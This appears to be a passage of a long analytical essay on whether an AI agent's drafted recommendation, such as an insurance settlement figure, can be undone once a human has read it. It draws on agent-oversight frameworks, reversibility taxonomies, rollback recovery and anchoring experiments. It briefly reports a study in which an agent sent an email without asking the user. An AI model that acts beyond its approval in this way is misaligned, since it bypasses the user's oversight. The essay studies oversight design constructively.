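# Is a drafted recommendation reversible once a human has read it?

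## The case for treating a draft as harmless

### Agents, tool calls and drafts

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to act. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT or Claude, and their tools are connections to other software. These tools let the model do things like read a folder, write to a database, send an email or make a payment. Each use of a tool is a tool call, and researchers usually measure agents' activity by counting these calls. An agent given a goal such as "deal with this complaint" plans a series of steps and may make dozens of calls before it stops.

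Agents increasingly take actions as well as look up information. *How are AI Agents used?*, the UK government's AI Security Institute's analysis of 177,436 publicly released tools, found that tools for taking action in other systems rose from 24% to 65% of monthly downloads over 16 months.

Organisations that deploy agents therefore have to decide when a person must approve what the agent does. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes four levels of human involvement. At the strictest level, the agent proposes and a human approves every action. At the second, the two work together and the agent needs approval at significant steps, such as before writing to a database. At the third, the agent needs approval only at critical points, such as before deleting a database. At the loosest, the agent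 acts alone and people may audit its work afterwards.

A draft is text or a proposed decision that an agent prepares for a person, who may accept, change or reject it. Drafts are one kind of advisory output, which is anything meant to inform a person's decision rather than carry it out, including scores, summaries and recommendations. Some of this work is consequential. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) mention in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* that agents at the bank DBS draft corporate credit assessments for about 1,500 employees.

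Suppose an agent in an insurance office reads the letters, medical reports and policy in a claim and drafts a recommendation to settle it for £30,000. A claims handler then opens the draft. Working through the same papers alone, the handler would have said £20,000. The agent cannot pay anyone. Only the handler can make the offer, and the handler can change the number or delete the draft and start again.

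The example doesn't show which figure is right. The agent may have found an invoice that the handler would have missed, in which case £30,000 is the better answer and the handler is right to move towards it. Or the agent may have counted one loss twice. In a real office nobody would know about the £20,000, because a handler who has read the draft can no longer produce an unaided figure.

### The argument in three premises

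People who let agents draft freely seldom spell out why. Written out, the reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. An action is low-stakes if someone can undo it.
2. A draft changes only a file, and someone can delete the file.
3. The reader is free to reject the draft.

So drafting needs little oversight.

Premise 1 is familiar from ordinary management. Amazon's 2016 letter to shareholders described many decisions as reversible, "two-way doors", and recommended a light-weight process for them. Premise 2 concerns the draft as a document stored on a server. If it is deleted, the claim folder looks as it did that morning. Premise 3 concerns what happens once the handler opens the draft. If £30,000 is wrong, the handler can say so, and any payment that follows is the handler's act, not the agent's.

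Treating a draft as harmless is an easy rule to apply, because software doesn't have to assess a document's content to distinguish a call that saves it from a call that sends it. The rule also reserves human attention for mistakes that can't be undone. IMDA considers continuous oversight of every agent workflow impractical at scale, and warns that constant approval requests can produce alert fatigue and automation bias (going along with a machine's output without properly checking it). A reviewer who has to approve every saved paragraph may well be worse at catching a bad payment.

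The argument also fits most people's experience of drafts. A meeting summary or a first version of a routine letter rarely does damage, and the reader fixes it or throws it away. When a draft does change the reader's mind, it is often because the draft is right, and readers want drafts for that kind of help.

Several published schemes for grading agent actions follow the same reasoning. Hsu and colleagues sort a bank agent's possible actions into twelve classes organised by reversibility. They grade "Draft for a person" and "Recommend / route" as "Fully reversible", external communication as "Hard to reverse" and moving funds as "Irreversible". They grade a case note in the bank's own system as only "Reversible", so on this scale a recommendation to a colleague is easier to take back than a note on file. In *Prioritizing Real-Time Failure Detection in AI Agents*, Partnership on AI, a non-profit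 that brings together companies and researchers, lists summarising and writing user-facing content under low stakes, and sending communications under irreversible actions.

The software company Dayos, one of IMDA's case studies, built its internal IT support along these lines. It scored each type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a human could realistically review each step. It rated about 60% of requests, such as password resets, as fully reversible, and the agent handles these without an engineer, subject to an audit of a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, the agent diagnoses the fault and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve before anything runs. The agent takes no part in the last 10%, which includes security changes. The safeguard for the middle group is the engineer's approval, which relies on Premise 3 because the engineer gives it after reading the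 agent's diagnosis.

Consumer products make a similar distinction. *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Anthropic's help page for linking its Claude model to Gmail, lists drafting emails without any condition, while sending, replying and forwarding require the user's approval by default. (Sending was still new in August 2026, when Tom's Guide's *Claude can now send Gmail emails* reported it.) However, the help page also has a general rule that each action on the user's behalf needs approval by default, and it is unclear whether saving a draft counts as one.

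Some supporters of this approach want evidence that reviewers reject bad drafts. Hsu and colleagues grade a draft as "Fully reversible", but they regard an assistant that drafts a wire transfer for one-click approval as riskier, judged on its actions alone, than a fully autonomous agent that can only read. They classify a deployment as having no step-by-step approval if its logs show people approving by reflex, whatever its settings. They also suggest planting harmless but materially wrong proposals to see how many the reviewers catch.

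### Anthropic's count of irreversible actions

Only 0.8% of AI agents' actions appeared irreversible in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026), which is the most striking figure in favour of the argument. The study sampled 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which other firms use to build Claude into their own products. About 8,000 of those calls appeared irreversible, and Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer. The study also found that 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop.

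By this standard, emailing an offer to the claimant in the insurance office example would count as irreversible, but saving the recommendation "settle this claim for £30,000" for the handler presumably would not.

Claude classified each call by how risky, autonomous and reversible the action looked, given the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point. Staff could not inspect the underlying data by hand because of privacy rules, but they checked the classifications against internal data where they could. Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none, so Anthropic treats its figures for human oversight as upper bounds.

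Anthropic had no reliable way to join separate calls into one session, so Claude classified each call on its own. Anthropic also had little information about the systems customers had built around the model. The company points out that human review may happen later in those systems, in which case there is more oversight than the figures indicate. But the same lack of information also hides a draft's effects on its reader. A call could show that an agent had saved a recommendation, but not whether someone then read it, believed it or set money aside because of it.

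The sample also counts calls rather than decisions. Software engineering made up nearly half of it, and Anthropic notes that work with many repeated file edits is overrepresented. If a coding agent makes 200 edits and a claims agent writes one recommendation, the coding agent counts 200 times as much, regardless of how much money depends on the recommendation.

I would be wrong to read the 0.8% as an error for any of these reasons.

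The low figure is believable as a measure of something narrower, how often a call by itself does something that nobody can take back. It is a fair reason not to require approval for every call, which Anthropic argues would add friction without necessarily adding safety.

### What students wanted to approve

People who use agents seem to make the same distinction. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) had 20 computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's machine. After each task, the students rated from 1 to 5 how much they trusted the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting.

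| Task | Trust | Wish for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Draft and send an email to a professor | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers and recommend one | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check which file to submit for a grade | 3.80 | 2.40 |

Students wanted to give approval significantly more for the email than for any other task, and all 20 mentioned that the agent had sent it without asking. They trusted the internship recommendation most of the five tasks. The submission check was designed as the highest-stakes task but scored much like the easy ones, so stakes alone do not explain the pattern. The researchers suggest that users treat advisory outputs differently from externally committed actions, which reach other people and cannot be recalled.

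Pochampally and colleagues caution that their sample was small and came from one university, that every student did the tasks in the same order, and that the documents were synthetic. The email task differed from the submission check in several ways, so the study cannot isolate irreversibility as the cause. The version of OpenClaw they used also sent emails without a preview, and some of the students' reaction was to that design choice.

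We also can't tell from the ratings whether the recommendation influenced the students, because the ratings record what the students were comfortable with, and the students did not rank the three internships before reading it. We would expect a low wish for approval whether recommendations leave people's judgement alone or sway them without their noticing.

### Where the premises meet the evidence

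Premise 3, that the reader is free to reject the draft, is formally true of the claims handler. Evidence on whether handlers use that freedom would come from counts of overrides (decisions that depart from the recommendation) and from research on the default effect, people's tendency to stay with the option that applies unless they change it. Legal rules on automated decisions are also relevant, because they must define when a recommendation that people routinely follow counts as the decision itself.

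Premise 2, that a draft changes only a file, can be tested against the widest range of evidence. Experiments on anchoring, the pull of a previously seen value on a later estimate, can show whether reading "£30,000" shifts the handler's own figure. Experiments that later withdraw or discredit the value can show whether the figure shifts back. Record-keeping practice determines whether a copy survives deletion, and studies of planning and commitment can help show what happens once a colleague has budgeted for £30,000. IMDA similarly says that changes agents make to data may be hard to reverse once they trigger downstream obligations, such as a contract.

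Premise 1 ties low stakes to reversibility, but a mistake that can be repaired may hurt people first. *Can You Undo It?* (2026), which proposes classifying agent actions by how one recovers from them, gives this as a reason not to let reversibility replace severity.

In *Low-stakes alignment*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano defines stakes as low when no handful of decisions makes much difference, so that only the system's average behaviour over a long period matters. More formally, let ρ be the most that any one output can change the expected value of the outcome, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before developers can retrain it on what has happened. The stakes are low when ρk, the total damage possible before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake. The definition does not mention undoing single actions.

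One £30,000 draft easily passes that test at a large insurer. Ten thousand drafts that all run a little high might also pass, provided someone notices and corrects the agent in time. Christiano worries about settings where people cannot understand what the system is doing and things can deteriorate "in a thousand tiny pieces". An insurer whose handlers all read the draft first has a version of that problem, because it no longer collects the unaided estimates that would show the drafts are running high. It could still delete all ten thousand files, but whether that would undo anything important depends on what has to be restored.

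## What it takes for an action to be reversible

### An action and its inverse

In automated planning, where programs search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, an action is reversible if some further sequence of actions restores the state that held before it. Later researchers replaced this yes-or-no test with degrees of reversibility, according to *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026).

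Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, apply the idea to agents built on language models. They call an action a reversible if it has an inverse, a⁻¹, such that

exec(a⁻¹) ∘ exec(a) ≡ id

An action is reversible if a second action can undo it exactly, leaving everything as it was before. For example, deleting a file reverses creating it. Actions like reading a file change nothing, so they need no inverse. An action is compensable if it has no exact inverse but a further step can leave the world in an acceptable state, as when a correction follows a mistaken email. The rest, such as a settled payment, are irreversible.

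These classes apply only to the world state, which is half of what Zhai and colleagues track. They describe an agent's state as a pair, (E, W). E is the epistemic state, which is the agent's context, beliefs and accumulated information. W is the world state, which is the changes the agent's actions have made to its environment. Software can always restore E by cutting off the agent's context at an earlier step, but W can be restored only as far as the actions allow.

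In the insurance office, E includes whatever the agent gathered from the claim papers, and W includes the saved draft recommending £30,000. Before anyone opens the draft, deleting the file and trimming the agent's context restores both. After the claims handler has read it, these steps still restore the folder and the agent, but they don't affect the handler. The handler's opinion could be part of W, since the handler is in the agent's environment, but not part of E, which belongs to the agent. If W includes that opinion, deleting the file is no longer an inverse, and the agent has no other action that is one.

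Zhai and colleagues study people who watch an agent work, see that the direction is wrong and change their instructions. Their formal model treats the new instruction as "exogenous and unpredictable", so it doesn't distinguish a user whose priorities shifted because of something the agent displayed from one who just got a call from their boss. That is fine for their purpose, which is to work out how efficiently an agent can absorb a change of plan, but it means their classes don't describe what a draft does to its reader.

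### Five classes and the outside party

The Reversibility Classes in *Can You Undo It?* are more explicit about who has seen what.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested rule for the agent |
|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, because no outside state changed | Act freely |
| R1, restorable | The actor has a record of the earlier state and can write it back, and nobody outside the actor's control saw the change | Act, then notify |
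| R2, compensable | A known further step reaches an acceptable equivalent at a bounded cost | Ask, or use a budget agreed in advance |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time |
| R4, irreversible | Nothing works: disclosure, unrecoverable destruction and the like | Never act alone |

Restoring an earlier state exactly requires a full record of it. The actor must already be able to write that state back without anyone else's help, and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the changed state.

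An unread draft in an ordinary document system with version history meets all three conditions. Once the handler has read the draft, the folder still meets the first two, but the handler's judgement meets neither, because nobody recorded what the handler would have said without it and nobody can restore that judgement.

Whether the third condition holds depends on who counts as outside. "Principal" is the paper's term for the actor under assessment. If the principal is the insurer, the handler works for it and is inside, so the draft stays at R1. If the principal is the agent, the handler is someone the agent does not control, and the draft is no longer R1. The wording allows both readings. Delivering content to someone who is clearly outside is R4 even if someone can delete the stored message, and no local exception can lower that grade.

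The same difficulty arose in a check of the paper's own ratings. Its registry grades 536 tools, and 115 of them (21.5%) are R4. That is a share of the tools available, not of actions taken, so it doesn't conflict with Anthropic's 0.8%. Shaad Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed 150 of the tools and rated 148. Sufi's ratings matched the registry for 75 tools, were stricter for 67 and looser for six. The disagreements came partly from different assumptions about outside observers and about who could carry out the recovery.

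I wouldn't put much weight on those numbers, and the paper doesn't either. Sufi gave the first nine ratings with explanations, then approved the other 139 in batches from an AI's proposals. At least one proposal was wrong because it didn't account for a browser search tool's ability to write a file. The proposals were drafted recommendations, and Sufi may have agreed with all of them on the merits. But nobody recorded Sufi's own view of those 139 tools before Sufi read the proposals, so nobody can now tell how much the proposals influenced the ratings.

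One of the paper's experiments suggests that returning to the earlier state is sometimes the wrong goal. In the experiment, an agent edited a file, and then a second writer changed a different paragraph. Restoring the saved copy to undo the agent's edit also erased the second writer's work in all four trials. A merge, which compares the versions and removes only the agent's change, kept that work. When both edits touched the same line, the merge failed and left the file unchanged.

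A handler who reads the draft and then spends an hour checking invoices has also done work worth keeping. Even if the insurer could restore the handler's mind to how it was that morning, it would want to remove only the draft's influence. But the draft and the checking both affect a single figure, so their effects are hard to separate, like two edits to the same line.

### What has already left the system

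*L3M* (Eisenach, George and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built at Amazon for running agents. Between "reversible" and "irreversible" effects, it has a third class, "agent-reversible", which seems to fit a draft that a human has read. For effects in this class, the system can restore the agent's own state, but "the world may already have seen the effect". Anyone who labels a tool's effects reversible must prove that undoing an operation restores exactly what was there before. For an agent-reversible effect, they must also name what the world may have observed.

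L3M uses this class for local commits in Git, the version-control system, not for drafts. It counts writing a file in the agent's own folders as fully reversible, because the system saves the old contents first. L3M gives no grade to what the model writes to its user in conversation. It controls tools through tokens, permissions that each call must carry, and Eisenach and colleagues list the model's prose to the human among the things they don't claim to control, calling it "a channel no token touches".

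They also let an agent take some irreversible actions without review, provided a human has limited their reach in advance. For example, an agent may upload code to a repository named in its token, although nobody can undo the upload. I think limited reach is a better defence of free drafting than reversibility. An insurer that sends each draft to one trained handler has limited who the draft can affect, whether or not the effect can be undone.

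Engineers of distributed systems, in which computers work together by exchanging messages, knew about this limit long before there were AI agents. Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues explain it in *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, published in 2002. Each process saves its state from time to time, and after a crash it restarts from one of these checkpoints. Suppose process A sends a message to process B, crashes, and restarts from a checkpoint it took before sending. B now holds a message that A's restored state has no record of sending. To remove the contradiction, B has to roll back too, as may any process that has received a message from B, and in the worst case every process returns to its initial state.

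Some recipients can't roll back. A printer can't take back a character it has printed, and a cash machine can't recover money it has paid out. Elnozahy and colleagues call such devices "the outside world". The output commit problem is that before a system sends anything to them, it must ensure that it can recover the state from which it is sending, whatever fails later. The reason, according to *A Survey on the Evolution of Stream Processing Systems* (2020), is that a system can restore its own state but generally can't retract its output.

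By that definition, the handler is part of the outside world. If the insurer deletes the draft after the handler has read it, the folder shows no recommendation but the handler remembers one. This is the same contradiction as between A and B, except that the handler has no checkpoint to return to. The comparison is limited because the output commit problem is about crashes and consistency, and a system could solve it while still sending out the wrong figure. Unlike a printer, a handler can also doubt or ignore a draft.

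According to the survey, systems must save each input they might need again, because the outside world may also be unable to supply the same input twice. *CoAgent* (2026) describes a similar precaution for agents' tools. Every tool has a "prepare" step that runs first and saves whatever the undo will need, because a deleted database can't be rebuilt from the command that deleted it. For a draft, the equivalent would be to write down the handler's £20,000 before the handler opens the file. That would save the number for later comparison, but it wouldn't give anyone a way to return the handler to their state of mind before reading the draft.

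In *DART*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) consider cases where others have already acted on an output. In their example, an agent proposes meeting times from three people's calendars and sends the invitations, but the calendar data turns out to be out of date. The system can roll back the first step and retry it, but the invitations are already out, and they may name a time that no valid retry would produce. Yang and colleagues therefore block a local rollback once a later step has used the output and committed to a result, and their system reruns the whole task instead. Under this rule, the recommendation in the office would stop being locally reversible when the handler makes the claimant an offer, not when the handler reads it. The office could not then rerun the whole task, because no one can rerun the handler.

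### An older measure from reinforcement learning

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) worked on a related problem in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by collecting reward. They wanted to discourage the agent from doing damage that its reward did not account for, like knocking over a vase on its way across a room. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, they subtract a penalty from the reward that depends on how far the agent has moved the world from some baseline.

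Reachability, R(x; y), measures how easily the agent can get from state x to state y. It ranges from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain), setting aside a discount for the number of steps. The simplest penalty based on it is 1 − R(c; b), where c is the current state and b is the baseline. But this penalty reaches its maximum of 1 after any irreversible action, so an agent that breaks a hundred vases gets the same penalty as an agent that breaks one.

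Relative reachability fixes this by counting how many states the agent has put out of reach:

d = (1/|S|) Σₛ max(R(b; s) − R(c; s), 0)

S is the set of all states, and |S| is the number of states. For each state s, the formula takes the loss in reachability compared with the baseline, counting gains as zero, and then averages these losses over all states.

We can apply this measure to the draft. Suppose the description of the world includes one yes-or-no fact, whether the handler has seen the £30,000, and that everything else in it can be changed back. Before the handler reads the draft, every state is reachable, including those where the handler has read it. Afterwards, the half of the states in which the handler hasn't seen the figure are unreachable, so d = ½. If we leave that fact out of the description, deleting the file restores everything, and d = 0. The calculation is the same in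 both cases, so the result depends on what the person describing the world chose to include.

The choice of baseline also matters. Krakovna and colleagues compared several in small grid worlds. In one, a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. An agent whose baseline was the world's starting state took the dish away, because eating it is irreversible. An insurer that used the handler's opinion at nine in the morning as its baseline would make a similar mistake, since it would count everything the handler learned from the medical reports as damage. Another baseline is the state the world would have reached if the agent had done nothing. For a draft, this is what the handler would think by now without it, which is a better comparison. But in one grid world, an agent with this baseline that was rewarded for rescuing a vase from a belt then put it back to break, as it would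 have if the agent had done nothing. Krakovna and colleagues preferred to ask what would have happened if the agent had skipped only its latest action, and to follow the effects forward in time.

### Cancelling, restoring and making up for it

A manager at the insurer can mark the recommendation "withdrawn" before or after the handler reads it. The recommendation is therefore revocable, meaning that someone can formally cancel it, but cancelling it does not necessarily undo its effects. NEA (2020), a report by the OECD's nuclear energy agency on underground waste repositories, similarly distinguishes reversibility from retrievability. A government can formally cancel a repository, but any waste already underground stays there until someone removes it.

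Verbruggen (2013), in *Revocability and reversibility in societal decision-making*, uses the words a little differently. He measures revocability by the cost of revoking an action, which changes over time. He defines reversibility as the ability to maintain and restore "the functional performance of a system", and it comes in degrees. It depends on how long the effects last, the cost of revoking the action, and substitutability, meaning whether something else can serve the same function as what was lost. Substitutability depends in turn on whether people value that exact thing or what it does.

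The effect of reading a draft is easier to reverse when someone else's opinion can replace the reader's. Once a handler has read the draft, the insurer can no longer get that handler's unaided opinion, but if any competent handler's opinion will do, it can give the papers to a colleague who hasn't seen the draft. This takes the colleague's time, but is easy to arrange at an insurer with fifty handlers. It is harder when only one person is qualified or everybody has read the draft.

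Most of the technical schemes distinguish restoration from compensation. *Task-State Governance* (2026), which deals with agents that operate ordinary screen interfaces, classifies clearing a draft text field as reversible and sending a cancellation after a mistaken notification as compensation. It also warns designers against creating an illusion of complete reversibility. Kang and colleagues score the difference in POLAR. A step with an exact inverse keeps its full score, up to 1, a step that allows only compensation loses part of its score, and an irreversible step or an external side effect scores 0. A sequence gets the score of its lowest-scoring step.

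Telling the handler "ignore that, the agent counted one loss twice" is compensation. In *Honest but Wrong*, Icard, Bourgne and colleagues (2026) present a formal model of assertion in which a retraction is a second act added to the first, because nobody can unsay a statement. In their example, a legal assistant honestly tells a client that the deadline for an appeal is 30 days, then learns that it is 15. A retraction on day ten leaves time to appeal, while one on day twenty comes too late, though Icard and colleagues argue that a duty of honesty still requires it.

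Their model assumes that a timely correction works completely, so the client stops relying on the wrong date. That is plausible for a deadline, where the right answer simply replaces the wrong one. It is less obvious for a settlement figure, where the correction removes a reason for £30,000 without supplying another number. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable even when a remedy exists, if the remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether it is. Similarly, when a handler says "I've put it out of my mind", the insurer may never know whether the correction fully worked.

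### The reader who was meant to see it

Here is how four of the schemes treat the draft and its reader.

| Scheme | Saving a draft file | Sending the content outside | The authorised reader's judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhai and colleagues | Reversible | Compensable, for an email | Not represented |
| *Can You Undo It?* | R1, if the three conditions hold | R4 | Depends on who counts as outside |
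| Eisenach and colleagues | Reversible | Beyond the reach of undo | Outside the permission system |
| Kang and colleagues | Depends on the inverse listed for the tool | Score of 0 | Counts only if someone lists it as a side effect |

Three of the four sources treat information as impossible to recall once it has gone to an outsider, and even Zhai and colleagues allow only compensation. None clearly covers the case where the reader is an employee who was supposed to see the information.

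Disclosure rules exist to protect secrets, so they reasonably don't treat reading by an authorised person as a leak. If every reading were R4, an agent would need permission before it answered a question. But a scheme designed for confidentiality doesn't grade a draft's influence on its reader. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends describing undo "at the level of consequence", because reverting a local file does not retract a release. For a draft, one such consequence is any change in the reader's opinion.

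### Four test cases

If a manager deletes an agent's saved draft before any person or other program has read it, saving the draft was reversible under every definition above. In that case, the usual argument for treating drafts as harmless is right. Similarly, if an agent writes five versions and shows the handler only the last, the handler loses nothing because of the first four. Deleting a draft may be riskier than saving it. In the browser tests in *Can You Undo It?*, text that a page had saved automatically came back after the tab closed, but unsaved text in a rich editor was lost in Chromium, Firefox and Safari.

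Suppose a handler works through the papers, arrives at £30,000 and only then opens a draft that recommends £30,000. The draft hasn't changed the handler's figure, so there is no earlier figure to restore. A rule based only on who has seen the content would still give this draft the same grade as one that moved the handler by £10,000, which is the hundred-vases problem again. However, the agreement might have made the handler more confident or less inclined to check the last invoice, and that would be something to undo.

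A handler might read the draft, put the claim aside for six months and forget the draft. The inverse-action definition doesn't cover this case, because nobody did anything to reverse it. The third condition in *Can You Undo It?* doesn't help, since the handler has still seen the draft. Verbruggen's attention to duration fits better, because an effect that fades on its own by the time anyone needs the judgement is less serious than one that lasts. But the handler may forget the draft and still remember the figure, or have a vague sense that the claim was expensive. Forgetting where the figure came from could even make it harder to correct. Whether influence outlasts memory in this way is an empirical question, and the evidence comes later.

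In the last case the reader is a second AI agent, which checks the first agent's work. It reads the £30,000 before the insurer discovers the double counting. The insurer can restore the checking agent to a checkpoint from before it read the draft and give it the papers again. Zhai and colleagues would say that the agent's epistemic state has gone back, and Elnozahy and colleagues would call this a receiver rolling back along with the sender. L3M has a command for this kind of rewind, after which the model no longer sees anything from later turns, although a permanent log keeps them.

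The reset must cover every place where the checking agent stores its memory, and it can't take back a message that the agent has already passed on to a person. The new run may also produce a different figure by chance, but the draft will not have influenced it. Whether reading a draft can be reversed therefore depends on whether the reader can be restored to an earlier checkpoint, which is not possible for a human reader.

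### The objection that nothing is reversible

One objection is that almost every action has some lasting effect. The handler can't recover the two minutes spent reading the draft, and a deleted file leaves traces on a disk. Sunstein (2010) notes in *Irreversibility* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time passes. If a trace in somebody's memory is enough to make a draft irreversible, then a weather report is irreversible too, and the word no longer helps anyone decide what an agent may do.

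A label that covers everything would also hinder useful work. Kang and colleagues tested a strict gate that refused any change the agent couldn't reverse with a score of at least 0.80. Average task performance rose in only eight of eighteen combinations of model and type of work, and stronger agents often did worse. The study measured task success, so it shows that refusing actions can lower performance, but not how much harm the gate prevented.

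The complaint is correct about absolute reversibility, but hardly anyone who uses the word in practice means that. Manson (2007) separates a thermodynamic, a medical and an economic sense of "irreversible", each with its own range of application. Eckerström Liedholm, in *Persistence and reversibility of wild animal welfare interventions*, gives the example of flour spilled on a floor. Most of the flour is easy to clean up, and nobody would call the spill irreversible even though the last particle is nearly impossible to find. *Can You Undo It?* sets a similar limit. Its test of whether a database had returned to its earlier state compared the tables and rows and ignored how the file was laid out on the disk.

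So reversibility needs four things filled in: a variable x, a tolerance ε, a time limit T and a budget C. An action is reversible in this sense if somebody with the authority to try can, for no more than C and before T runs out, bring x to a value with

|x − b| ≤ ε

and have it stay there. The baseline b is either the value of x before the action or the value it would have had without the action. For a handler who was going to work on the claim anyway, it should be the second.

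Suppose the handler would have reached £20,000 alone, but reads the draft, hears that it was wrong and settles on £23,000. If the insurer accepts a difference of up to £5,000, it has undone the draft's effect. If it accepts only £1,000, it hasn't, unless it has the budget to ask a colleague who never saw the draft and it is content with any competent handler's figure. The answer can also differ from one claim to the next.

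A relative definition is easy to abuse, because whoever chooses the variable can choose the answer. The scheme for bank agents that grades a draft as "Fully reversible" is right if x is the file, which the insurer can restore exactly, in a second and at no cost. If x is the handler's figure, determining the tolerance, time and cost requires evidence about people who have read a number and then had to come up with their own. Inspecting the software isn't enough.

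## How a recommendation shifts the judgement of the person who reads it

### A number from a wheel

Psychologists have studied for half a century how seeing a number affects the estimates people then make. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment. The researchers spun a wheel marked from 0 to 100 in front of each participant, having rigged it to stop at either 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, then asked for the participant's own estimate. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not shrink the difference.

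This pull is called anchoring, and the number people see first is the anchor. The wheel matters because its number carried no information about the UN. The blog post *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?* (Collins, 2025) contrasts the wheel with asking people whether Elvis died before or after the age of 75, where they might reasonably assume that the questioner chose 75 for a reason.

Tversky and Kahneman attributed the anchor's effect to insufficient adjustment. People start at the anchor, move towards a more plausible figure and stop too soon. The anchor can even come from their own arithmetic. In another test, one group of high-school students had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, while a second group got the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is only enough for the first few steps, which produce a larger number in the descending order. The median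 estimates were 2,250 for the descending order and 512 for the ascending order, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

Other psychologists put more weight on selective recall. To decide whether the UN figure is above or below 65%, people consider whether it could be 65%, which brings to mind facts that fit a high number, such as the many African states that joined in the 1960s. They still have those facts in mind when they make their estimate. A claims handler who considers whether £30,000 could be right may likewise think of the claimant's long physiotherapy and lost overtime, but not of the doctor's note about a quick recovery.

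Both processes may be at work. If the handler just stopped adjusting too soon, more time or effort should help. But if the draft changed which facts came to mind, the handler now has reasons for a higher figure, and those reasons would still seem good even if the handler forgot the draft.

### Measuring the pull

Researchers who study advice usually ask people for a first estimate, show them the advice and then ask for a final estimate. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person covers:

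weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the handler writes down £20,000, reads the draft recommending £30,000 and settles on £25,000. The weight is (25,000 − 20,000) / (30,000 − 20,000) = 0.5. A handler who ignores the draft has a weight of 0, and one who adopts its figure has a weight of 1. A final figure of £35,000 gives a weight of 1.5, and £15,000 gives −0.5 because the handler has moved away from the advice.

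If the handler's first figure is already £30,000, the formula divides by zero and gives no result, even if the draft has made the handler more confident. An average weight can also mislead. If half the handlers ignore the draft and the other half copy it, the average is 0.5, although nobody moved halfway.

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) collects benchmarks from earlier research. People typically move about 30% of the way towards someone else's advice. The average was about 45% in one set of experiments with algorithmic advice, and about 54% among general practitioners who used an algorithm to assess cancer risk. By these figures, a handler who ends at £25,000 is fairly typical.

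### Pathologists with and without AI

Rosbach and colleagues also ran their own experiment with 28 people who work in pathology. Twenty-five were pathologists, and more than half of the group had over 15 years' experience. The participants estimated the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images again with an AI's estimate on the screen. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

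The AI, a working image-analysis system, was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. Genetic tests need enough tumour DNA to work, so if a pathologist overestimates the share of tumour cells in a sample that has too few, the test may miss a mutation.

| | No countdown | Ten-second countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.55 | 15.29 |
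| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.74 | 12.23 |
| Weight on the expert's own first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |
| Correct answers that became wrong in line with the AI | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those cases, in percentage points | 19.42 | 27.79 |

The weights come from a statistical model that predicts each expert's second estimate from their first estimate and the AI's. Over all 560 judgements, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's first estimate had a weight of 0.55. Rosbach and colleagues also calculated a version of the weight of advice that always lies between 0 and 1, which averaged 0.51. This version ignores whether the expert moved toward the AI's estimate or away from it, so it would give 0.25 to the handler who read £30,000 and moved down from £20,000 to £15,000.

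The AI made the experts more accurate on average. Rosbach and colleagues also checked whether each estimate fell on the right side of 25%, the threshold for one kind of DNA sequencing. In 67 cases, an expert switched sides to agree with the AI. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of these cases. In the other 38, about 7% of all judgements, it replaced a right answer with a wrong one. These reversals were no more common under the countdown, but the errors in them were larger.

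Experts with more experience relied on the AI less. Those who felt more confident while using the AI relied on it more.

The experts gave less weight to worse advice, but still gave it some. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the expert's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further from the truth.

These weights probably overstate the AI's influence, because no group judged the images a second time without AI. A pathologist who ignored the AI and looked at each image afresh would still give somewhat different estimates by chance. The new estimates would also tend to resemble the AI's, because both are estimates of the same true percentage. The model would then give the AI some weight even though it had no influence.

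The same problem affects the comparison between good and bad advice. The AI was more likely to beat an expert's first estimate when that estimate was unusually poor. The expert's second estimate for those images would tend to be closer to the truth, and so closer to the AI's, even without help. This problem may also explain some of the countdown's effect, since hurried first estimates were less accurate and so would predict the second ones less well. A group that repeated the task without the AI would have shown how much of the change between estimates came from the AI.

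### Peer reviewers and their own first scores

*Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review* (Liu, Jecmen and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial with academic reviewers that did include a group who never saw the anchor. At many computer science conferences, reviewers score a paper, read the authors' reply and may then revise their scores. Authors often complain that reviewers barely change them, and the trial tested whether anchoring was the reason.

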